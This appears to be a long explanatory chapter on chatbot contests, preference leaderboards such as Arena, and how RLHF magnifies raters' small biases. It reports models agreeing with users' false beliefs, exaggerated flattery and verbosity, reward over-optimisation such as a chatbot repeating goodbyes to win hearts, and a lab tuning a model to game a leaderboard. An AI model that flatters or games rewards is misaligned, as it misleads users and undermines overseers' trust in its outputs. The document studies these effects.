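A program can compliment or insult someone without knowing anything about the subject of the conversation. PC Therapist could call a judge cute without knowing who Muddy Waters was, and MGonz could tell anyone to shut up. Such remarks are about the person the program is talking to, and that person tends to reply about themselves. The 1995 judge defended their own intelligence, and the stranger at Drake defended his sex life. Quarrels and flirtations can also be what Richard Wallace called "state-less", so neither program needed to remember what had already been said.

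Insults have one advantage over compliments for a program that can't follow a conversation. Angry people often ignore what others say to them, so an insult that doesn't fit the previous message may still seem natural. A compliment sounds insincere if it has nothing to do with the person receiving it. But insults drive people away, including most of those who talked to MGonz. Contest judges had to stay until their time was up, so a rude program was at much less risk of losing them.

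Which approach works better also depends on what people are deciding. Nass and Yen reported that people thought a computer that criticised was more intelligent than one that praised, although critics are generally less liked. A bad temper could make a partner seem human to a Loebner judge, but someone choosing the better of two answers has little reason to reward an insult. They may well prefer agreement, since Cheng (2025) found that people are drawn to AI that validates them.

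## Contests that asked which chatbot people preferred

In 2017 a new contest, the Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI), had judges discuss a paragraph from a news article with a partner. As in the Turing test, judges did not know whether the partner was a program or another person, according to *The RLLChatbot* (2018), a paper about one of the entries. But instead of guessing which it was, they scored the conversation from 1 to 5 for quality, breadth and engagement. They could also vote single replies up or down during the chat. A program could therefore do well without seeming human, as long as people enjoyed talking to it.

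In the second contest, ConvAI2, each program played a character described in a short profile, with lines such as "I like to ski". According to *TransferTransfo* (2019), judges scored fluency, consistency and engagingness, then tried to identify which of two profiles the program had been given. Eugene Goostman's character had excused its mistakes, but a ConvAI2 program could make further mistakes by failing to match its profile.

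The organisers also tested the programs automatically. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019) reports that a team called Hugging Face won these tests by a wide margin. The judges preferred Lost in Conversation and put Hugging Face second out of 23 entrants.

### Ratings from Alexa users

In 2016, Amazon launched the Alexa Prize, a yearly contest for university teams. Someone who asked an Alexa device to chat got one of the competing programs at random, without learning which. Afterwards, Alexa asked how the person felt, on a scale from 1 to 5, "about speaking with this socialbot again", according to *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018). To win the grand prize, a program had to keep people talking for 20 minutes and earn an average rating of 4.

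Loebner entrants had complained that they got little feedback. Amazon passed users' ratings and comments on to the teams, according to *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020). Before the first finals, the average rating across all programs rose from 2.76 to 3.16.

Individual ratings varied widely. *Sounding Board* (2018) gives a month of results for one program, which held 160,210 conversations of at least three turns. Users rated 43% of them, with an average of 3.65; 40% of the ratings were a 5 and 23% were a 1 or 2. The standard deviation was 1.40, so with only a hundred ratings each, two equally good programs could easily differ by 0.2 through luck. With nearly 70,000 ratings, luck hardly matters, but they don't show what users thought of the other 57% of conversations. More extraverted and more open users also tended to give higher ratings.

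Amazon trained a model on 60,000 rated conversations to predict users' ratings, as described in *Conversational AI* (2018), its account of the first contest. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.352 with the real ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Amazon called this strong, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Prediction was difficult partly because users gave a single score to a whole conversation, which might have had both good and bad stretches.

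Findings conflict on whether longer conversations got higher ratings. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) found no relationship between length and rating in data from the 2017 contest. Longer conversations contained more praise for the program, but they also gave users more chances to praise it. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) reported that the number of turns had predicted ratings at least as well as any other simple measure. The results could depend on whether researchers counted the many chats that users started by accident and left after a turn or two. If longer chats do get higher ratings, that may be because people stay when they are already enjoying themselves.

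Steering the conversation still helped to raise ratings. To score each topic, the developers of Athena, another Alexa Prize program, multiplied the number of utterances in each rated conversation by that conversation's rating and added up the results. *Athena 2.0* (2021) reports that choosing topics with the help of these scores raised the average rating from 3.85 to 4.02 and made conversations about 9% longer. HeX and Converse had also led judges towards subjects the programs could handle, but their programmers had to guess which subjects would work.

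### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

The best-known preference leaderboard began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and is now called Arena. It had more than five million users a month when it took its present name.

A user types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The user knows that both answers come from machines, so a model gains nothing by seeming human.

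A model's share of wins depends on its opponents, so Arena estimates scores for all the models together, choosing the scores that best fit the whole set of votes. Beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one, and two models can be ranked without being compared directly. On the usual scale, a model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests, excluding ties.

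### What wins votes

In August 2024 the leaderboard's operators investigated why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their method, called style control. They added length to the calculation as if it were another competitor with its own score. If long answers tend to win whoever writes them, length gets the credit instead of the models. They measured the difference in length between answers A and B as:

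(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

By this measure, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) are nearly equal in length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are far apart. The operators measured differences in headings, bold text and lists the same way.

Length had the largest effect on which chatbot people preferred, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. After the operators adjusted the rankings for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and the top model stayed first.

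In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues looked at a wider range of traits in 10,000 Arena conversations from summer 2024. For each trait, they had an AI model decide which of the two answers showed more of it, then checked how often voters had chosen that answer. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no connection.

| Voters tended to choose the answer that... | Strength | Voters tended to reject the answer that... | Strength |
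|---|---|---|---|
| had more structured formatting | 0.17 | was more concise | −0.09 |
| was more verbose | 0.16 | had a more avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| was more factually correct | 0.11 | admitted limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| gave more examples | 0.10 | refused to answer | −0.05 |
| made more confident statements | 0.10 | ended with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

All these connections are weak, and some traits occur together. The AI model may also have been wrong about which answer was more correct. Still, correctness had a positive score too, so voters did not reward style alone. Expertise seems to make some difference, as Findeis and colleagues found in another set of ratings that experts favoured verbose answers somewhat less than non-experts did. The strengths were 0.30 and 0.32 for two groups of experts and 0.37 for both groups of non-experts.

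Tone also affected votes. Arena had an AI model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very positive answers beat them 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked for insults. In 1994, Charles Platt's rudeness had made him seem human, though nobody had asked him to be rude. When Arena adjusted its ranking for tone and emoji as well as style, xAI's expressive Grok-3 fell and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

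### Does style control find the better model?

A longer answer may win because it looks impressive or because it is more complete. If it is more complete, adjusting for length removes something users were right to value. The operators acknowledged this problem in 2024, and newer evidence from France suggests it is serious.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar leaderboard run by the French government. They controlled for which model wrote each answer and for several features of style at once. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, a small advantage that would turn an even contest into about 53 to 47. The corresponding increase was 8% for length and 17% for varied vocabulary.

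Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. It was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3% higher odds when they voted after several. Vocabulary mattered almost as much in longer conversations as after one exchange. Perhaps people pay less attention to formatting once they have read more, but users decided whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

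The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, while its gpt-oss-120b fell 48. To check whether the new order was better, Zilinskas and colleagues compared it with test results that do not depend on votes. The original ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the broadest of these tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The correlation fell to 0.70 after they adjusted for formatting and to 0.64 after the full adjustment. The first drop is small enough to be chance, and the index covered only 38 of the models, but the results are no evidence that style control reveals which models are more capable. Zilinskas and colleagues recommended publishing both rankings.

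### Meta's two versions of Llama 4

A company can also shape a model to suit the voters. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. The launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, but that score belonged to "an experimental chat version", not the model that people could download.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Findeis and colleagues gave the same requests to the public version and compared the answers. In nearly every pair, the experimental version was more verbose, used more bold and italics, and was more enthusiastic, scoring 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 on these traits, where the maximum is 1.

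LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that the entry's name included "Experimental". But readers had no notice that the score did not apply to the model they could download. When LMArena tested that model, it ranked 32nd.

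This is a clear case of a developer optimizing for the measure, as Goodhart's law describes. It is less useful for estimating how many points style is worth, because the two versions may also have differed in other ways.

### Testing 27 versions in private

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the leaderboard gave large companies an unfair advantage. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They studied two million contests involving 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed versions on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten in the first three months of 2025. A company could see every version's score and publish only the best.

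Choosing the best score exaggerates a model's quality, because each score depends partly on which users happened to vote. The highest of 27 scores probably belongs to a good version that also scored higher by chance. To show the role of chance, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

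How much a company gains from this is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper puts it at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena replied that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It added that any company could test several versions, and that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped.

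A company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits even if they differ only by luck, so the criticism holds despite the overlap. Arena's point about new votes is stronger, because a lead due to luck should fade as new votes come in. But a version that wins because voters like long, cheerful answers will keep winning with new voters. Arena argued that a lasting gain has to come from a substantially better model, which is true only if "better" means preferred by voters.

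The two sides also argued about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from the contests and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena complained that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8% and said the true figure was 40.9%. The paper's figure of about 9% covered only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings it to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

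Access to this data could help a company train for the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed requests and an AI judge, so the result does not show how people would have voted.

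### Arena's rules since 2025

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time, and to publish every score. Arena did neither. Under its May 2025 policy, if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes (LMArena, 2025). That September, it began marking the score of any model that had first competed anonymously, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

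Other rules deal with the problem that Llama 4 exposed. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that gets a score for a model before its full release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model is different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Companies may still test several versions privately and release the one that voters like best.

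Arena has also found new biases in its votes. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests partway through. In these contests, users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases. It has also added rankings that rely less on opinion. One, introduced in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the files a model makes. Another, from October, tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task.

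Arena also has a conflict of interest. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a page for investors, points out that companies on the public leaderboard pay Arena for private evaluations. This is not evidence that any payment has changed a ranking.

### Contest tactics under the two questions

Typing errors, which might have made a program seem human, no longer helped it once people were choosing the better answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

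The table compares how each tactic did under the two questions. The last column is a judgement based on evidence of uneven quality, because nobody has tested the same program under both questions.

| Tactic | When judges looked for the human | When people chose what they liked | Did it still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging questions | Hid what a program could not understand | Avoidant answers and refusals lost votes | Mostly stopped |
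| Not admitting ignorance | Non sequiturs did better than "I don't know" | Confident answers gained votes | Yes |
| Steering towards good topics | Converse won with scripted topics | Athena's ratings rose | Yes, in open-ended chat |
| Asking questions back | Kept judges busy | Closing with a question cost a few votes on Arena | Apparently not on Arena |
| A persona that excuses failure | Made mistakes seem like character | ConvAI2 judges scored consistency | Probably stopped |
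| Typing errors | Many people took them for a human sign | Raters marked down bad grammar | Stopped |
| Rudeness | Platt ranked as the most human | Very negative answers narrowly beat neutral ones | Probably only on request |
| Enthusiasm | Little evidence that it won contests | Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time | Appeared |
| Length | Hutchens thought it helped, but later bots kept messages short | Had the largest style effect on Arena in 2024 | Became much more important |
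| Polished formatting | Could reveal an AI assistant | Headings, lists and bold text went with more votes | Appeared |

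## How training turns a rater's small bias into a model's habit

Most of the preferences researchers found in Arena's votes were weak. A weak preference would often make no difference in a contest with ten judges, but in training it can make a model do most of the time what it used to do only occasionally. Two formulas explain how, one for the reward model and one for the training that uses it.

### From raters' choices to a reward

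Developers commonly base the reward model on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score, here called its reward. It assumes that a rater's chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, r(A) and r(B) are the answers' rewards, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2.

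To train a reward model, developers work in the other direction, from choices to rewards. The gap that fits a given probability P is the natural logarithm of the odds:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If raters prefer A 55% of the time, the odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22, and the gap is about 0.20. On Arena's scale, this would be a lead of about 35 points.

### What the penalty does

In the last step of RLHF, developers weigh the reward against the penalty for moving too far from the original model. They try to make this quantity as large as possible:

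average reward − β × D

Here β (beta) is the strength of the penalty, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the original. If the original model gives answer A with probability p₀(A) and the trained model gives it with probability p(A), then D is the average of ln(p(A) / p₀(A)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model concentrates on answers it used to give rarely.

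When the total is as large as it can be, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve it. This happens when the reward minus β × ln(p / p₀) is the same for every answer. Rearranging the equation for two answers gives:

p(A) / p(B) = p₀(A) / p₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(reward difference / β). Halving β squares this multiplier, so a weaker penalty can change the odds greatly.

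### From 20% to 93%

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds that they think it can, which is wrong. The original model agrees 20% of the time and corrects them the other 80%, so the odds of agreement are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, so its reward is 0.20 higher than the correction's.

If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7.4. The new odds are 1.86, so the model agrees about 65% of the time. The table shows the result for other penalties.

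| Penalty β | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. The model's odds shift by a factor of 1.22, the raters' own odds, when β is 1, and by 1.22 to the tenth power when β is 0.1.

The penalty also explains why the model doesn't agree every time. If we count a correction as zero reward and set β to 0.1, a model that always agreed would earn 0.20 and lose 0.16 to the penalty, leaving 0.04. A model that agreed 65% of the time would earn 0.13 and lose 0.05, leaving 0.08.

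By the same arithmetic, if raters preferred the correction 55% of the time, training with a β of 0.1 would cut agreement from 20% to about 3%.

The example assumes that all agreeing answers are equally good, and that all corrections are as good as each other. It also assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' 55% exactly, that training reaches the best possible balance, and that no other signal, such as a check for correctness, affects the reward. Real training meets none of these conditions fully. The size of β also means little unless the scale of the rewards is known. The figures show how strongly training can magnify a preference, but they don't predict how often any real model agrees with its users.

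### Why more raters don't help

Collecting more ratings averages out errors that differ randomly from rater to rater, but not a preference that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) illustrates this with raters whose judgement changes because their work is distressing. Suppose a fifth of all ratings come from people in this state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer as a result. Overall preference for that answer then rises from 50% to 53%, however many people are rating. This gives the comforting answer a reward 0.12 higher than the alternative. If β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, is 0.1, training more than triples the odds of a comforting answer.

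Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this effect of distress on raters as a hypothesis that still needs testing. But their calculation holds for any preference raters share, such as one for agreement or familiar wording. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that raters tend to favour text to which a language model already assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that predicts raters perfectly will reproduce this preference, and more data won't remove it.

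### When training makes a model agree more

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper first released in February, worked out when training on a reward increases sycophancy. They used a narrow definition, agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Their result does not require all agreeing answers to have the same reward:

change in agreement = Cov(g, exp(r / β)) / Z

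In this formula, g is 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, r is the answer's reward, and Z is the average of exp(r / β) over the original model's answers. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore rises if the original model's agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(r / β) than its corrections. The paper's β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty. In the example about muscle, the covariance is 1.03 and Z is 2.29, so agreement rises by 1.03 / 2.29, or 45 percentage points, from 20% to 65%.

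If the penalty is strong, so that training changes the model only a little, agreement rises when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. If the original model never agrees with a particular false belief, the covariance is zero and training has no agreement to amplify.

With a weaker penalty, the average reward can be a poor guide to what training will do, because exp(r / β) gives great weight to the highest rewards. Suppose that nine-tenths of the agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. The crude answers lower the average reward for agreement to slightly below that for correction. With a very strong penalty, a β of 20, agreement falls very slightly from 20%. But at a β of 1 it rises to 25%, and at 0.1 it reaches 93%, because training has almost eliminated the crude answers and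 made the tactful ones far more common.

Raters in this example choose the agreeing answer 54% of the time overall, even though its average reward is lower. Shapira and colleagues proved in general that knowing which answer wins more often is not enough to tell which has the higher average reward, because a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins.

They suggest that a rater might favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. The second reason would matter most if the rater also wrote the request, so they conjecture, but have not tested, that such ratings produce more sycophantic models. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from a chatbot's own users would carry more of this bias than ratings from people hired to judge strangers' conversations.

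Including opinions from both sides of a debate would not solve the problem, because raters who favour whatever the user believes will reward opposite answers when users hold opposite views. The reward model can then learn to reward agreement in both cases.

### How often rewards favour agreement

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human preferences. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply with "Are you sure?" For each question, they had a language model write 128 answers, telling it to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half.

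The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward than the correcting answers on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and a lower one on the rest. The largest reward model had more than ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest, but scored agreeing answers higher about as often.

The researchers then checked whether these differences predicted behaviour. They had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N sampling. With more answers to choose from, agreement rose on the questions where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. A model also agreed more often after RLHF than before.

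The instructions may have affected the first measurement. A model told to support the user probably wrote more warmly and confidently, and the reward models may have rewarded this style more than the agreement itself. The researchers did not control for length or tone.

### Subtracting the advantage

Shapira and colleagues also proposed a correction, which is to subtract an amount λ (lambda) from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They calculated the smallest λ that stops agreement from rising:

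λ = β × ln(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r / β) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over the corrections. If the result is negative, λ is zero, because training would not have increased agreement. The aim is only to prevent an increase. In the muscle example, λ is 0.20, which exactly cancels the raters' preference and keeps agreement at 20%, the rate before training.

Of the models that meet this condition, the corrected one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it should keep most of the benefits of the ratings. Setting a separate λ for every question would be impractical, so developers could use one value for all of them.

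The proof is sound, but the method requires a program that can detect when an answer agrees with the user, and developers who know which beliefs are false. An answer can support a mistaken belief without openly agreeing with it, for example by mentioning only the evidence for it. If the program misses such answers, training may make them more common. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

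### Optimising a reward model too far

The fault described so far lies in the raters' preferences, which the reward model predicted correctly. A reward model can also mispredict what raters want, and further training can then make answers worse by the raters' own standards. This problem is called over-optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because measuring this with people would have been expensive. The researchers labelled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model and used most of them to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores and scored its answers with the gold model as well. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

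For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

The distance d is the square root of D, the measure used in the penalty, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks when d is a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning, the method used in RLHF, followed a similar curve with ln d in place of the second d. The researchers worked out the best-of-N curve from choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

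Gao and colleagues gave answer length as an example of what can go wrong. If longer answers always get better ratings, a reward model may learn that length is good. Training then produces answers longer than any the raters saw, and the extra length stops being an improvement. The researchers had seen models write very long answers where a short one would have been better. In their experiments, the penalty did not prevent this decline in quality. It had much the same effect as stopping the training earlier, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

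*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs when developers train the language model directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the problem to changes in the model during training, which make its answers less and less like the ones people rated.

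Collecting new ratings as the model changes slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). A larger reward model can also help. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

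Collecting more ratings helps only a little. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the largest possible improvement grows roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%. Developers who let the model move further than their data supports gain nothing and risk over-optimisation. The formula closely fitted experiments that used a large reward model in place of people, but Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human raters.

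### A few programs a year or millions of answers

Contests also selected for whatever pleased judges, but much more weakly than training does. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training at Meta that can be compared numerically with the contests. Meta's chatbot let users mark a message with a heart, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one. They used it alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The number of answers tried is an estimate based on their settings.

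| | Loebner Prize, 1991 | Meta's training |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6 programs | About 5 million answers |
| Human verdicts | 60 on programs, from ten judges | 1 million messages, marked with a heart or not |
| Time until the next attempt | A year | About 10 to 15 seconds |
| Who made the changes | Programmers | An algorithm |

With so few judges, an entrant could hardly detect a small preference. Suppose each of ten judges had a 55% chance of preferring a flattering program to an equally good rival. The flattering program would win a majority of the judges only about half the time, tie 23% of the time and lose 26% of the time. With 100,000 comparisons, the observed share would usually fall within 0.3 percentage points of 55%, and the reward model could learn the preference reliably.

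Best-of-n sampling gives another way to compare the two. The distance D from choosing the best of n random answers is at most ln n − (n − 1) / n. That limit is about 1 for the best of six, the number of programs in Boston, and about 10 for the best of 60,000, the number Gao and colleagues used.

But programmers designed their contest entries deliberately. Hutchens, for example, based HeX on what he had learned from old transcripts. A programmer could learn more from one revealing conversation than from thousands of hearts, because the programmer could work out why a reply had failed. An entrant could also invent something new, such as the persona of a boy from Odesa. RLHF, by contrast, multiplies the odds of answers that a model already gives at least occasionally. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the writing that models learn from contains most of the ways people charm and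 evade one another.

### Habits that nobody designed

Contest programmers used tactics they thought might work, but training can spread a habit that nobody thought of, as long as the habit tends to go with higher rewards.

The clearest case comes from the hearts users gave to messages from Meta's chatbot. Users often gave one at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Han and colleagues trained one version of the model with a moderate weight on hearts and another with a heavy weight. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the first and 2.8% in the second. The second version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. In one example, a model responded to a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

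Contest programmers would have had little reason to make their programs leave early, since that would have wasted time with the judge. Meta's users, however, could give a heart at any moment with no effort. Converse and Eugene Goostman kept asking questions, while both of Meta's versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

In a test with real users, the training did increase hearts as intended, by 9.7% for the moderate version and 28% for the heavily trained one. Both versions also wrote more cheerfully, but their scores from the reward model for helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. Checking for known tricks would not have caught everything. The researchers had made sure that the reward for hearts did not depend much on length, and answers stayed about as long as before, but the goodbyes still increased.

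A habit can also spread beyond the situation in which training rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to fill its metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had used a reward to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked, that reward scored answers that mentioned these creatures higher than other answers to the same problems. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

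During training, however, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy personality as in answers with it. OpenAI then used some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, as examples for further training, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI did not explain whether human ratings had shaped the Nerdy reward, so this is evidence of how a bias in a reward spreads, but not of what raters like.

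OpenAI took months to find the cause of the goblins, even though they are easy to notice. Staff had measured a 175% rise in the word "goblin" after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but it did not seem alarming. They retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before they understood the problem, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to reduce mentions of goblins. Weintraub, by contrast, could have deleted PC Therapist's typing errors, because he had put them there himself.

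## Sycophancy in models trained on ratings

A model's habit of agreeing with users is harder to spot than a habit of mentioning goblins, because people enjoy agreement and are often right. The contest results give some reason to expect this habit. In 1995 the judges preferred a program that joked to one that admitted ignorance, and Arena's voters later favoured confident answers over ones that admitted uncertainty. If raters reward whatever pleases them, a model trained on their ratings will probably please users even when it should correct them.

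### Four ways of agreeing with a user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants whose developers had used human ratings in training: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. They measured four kinds of sycophancy, and the assistants consistently showed it:

- The user asked for comments on an argument, a poem or a solution to a maths problem. The assistants were more positive if the user claimed to have written it or to like it, and more negative if the user disliked it.
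- The assistant answered a factual question correctly, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants sometimes went on to replace the correct answer with a wrong one, even after stating that they were highly confident.
- The user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being really not sure. This lowered accuracy by up to 27%, in the case of Llama 2. GPT-4 resisted best.
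- The user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the real poet when asked directly.

These models are now old, but later researchers have reused the tests. The "Are you sure?" challenge is especially relevant to where sycophancy comes from.

### What the raters rewarded

Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from the ratings that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more assertive and which came closer to the user's views. They then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice:

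P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that raters seem to give the feature. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in reward broken down by feature. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

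No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so the data both encouraged and discouraged sycophancy.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) repeated this kind of analysis with a stricter definition of sycophancy, which excludes agreeing with someone who is right. They had an AI model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, from strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied this to Anthropic's ratings, Arena votes and Community Alignment, a set of ratings from people in five countries. The last column of the table leaves out ties.

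| Ratings | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Wins for the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and say it often appears where the user deserved agreement. They conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. But 59% is more than the 55% in the earlier example about muscle and fat, where a small preference became a habit under a weak penalty. Some of the agreement was also undeserved. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred answer was more agreeable by 23.4 percentage points among Arena's voters and 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, but less agreeable by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

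Arena's voters judge answers to their own requests, so the large margin there fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the request themselves. This isn't a test of the conjecture, because the three sets also differ in what people asked and in the instructions they received.

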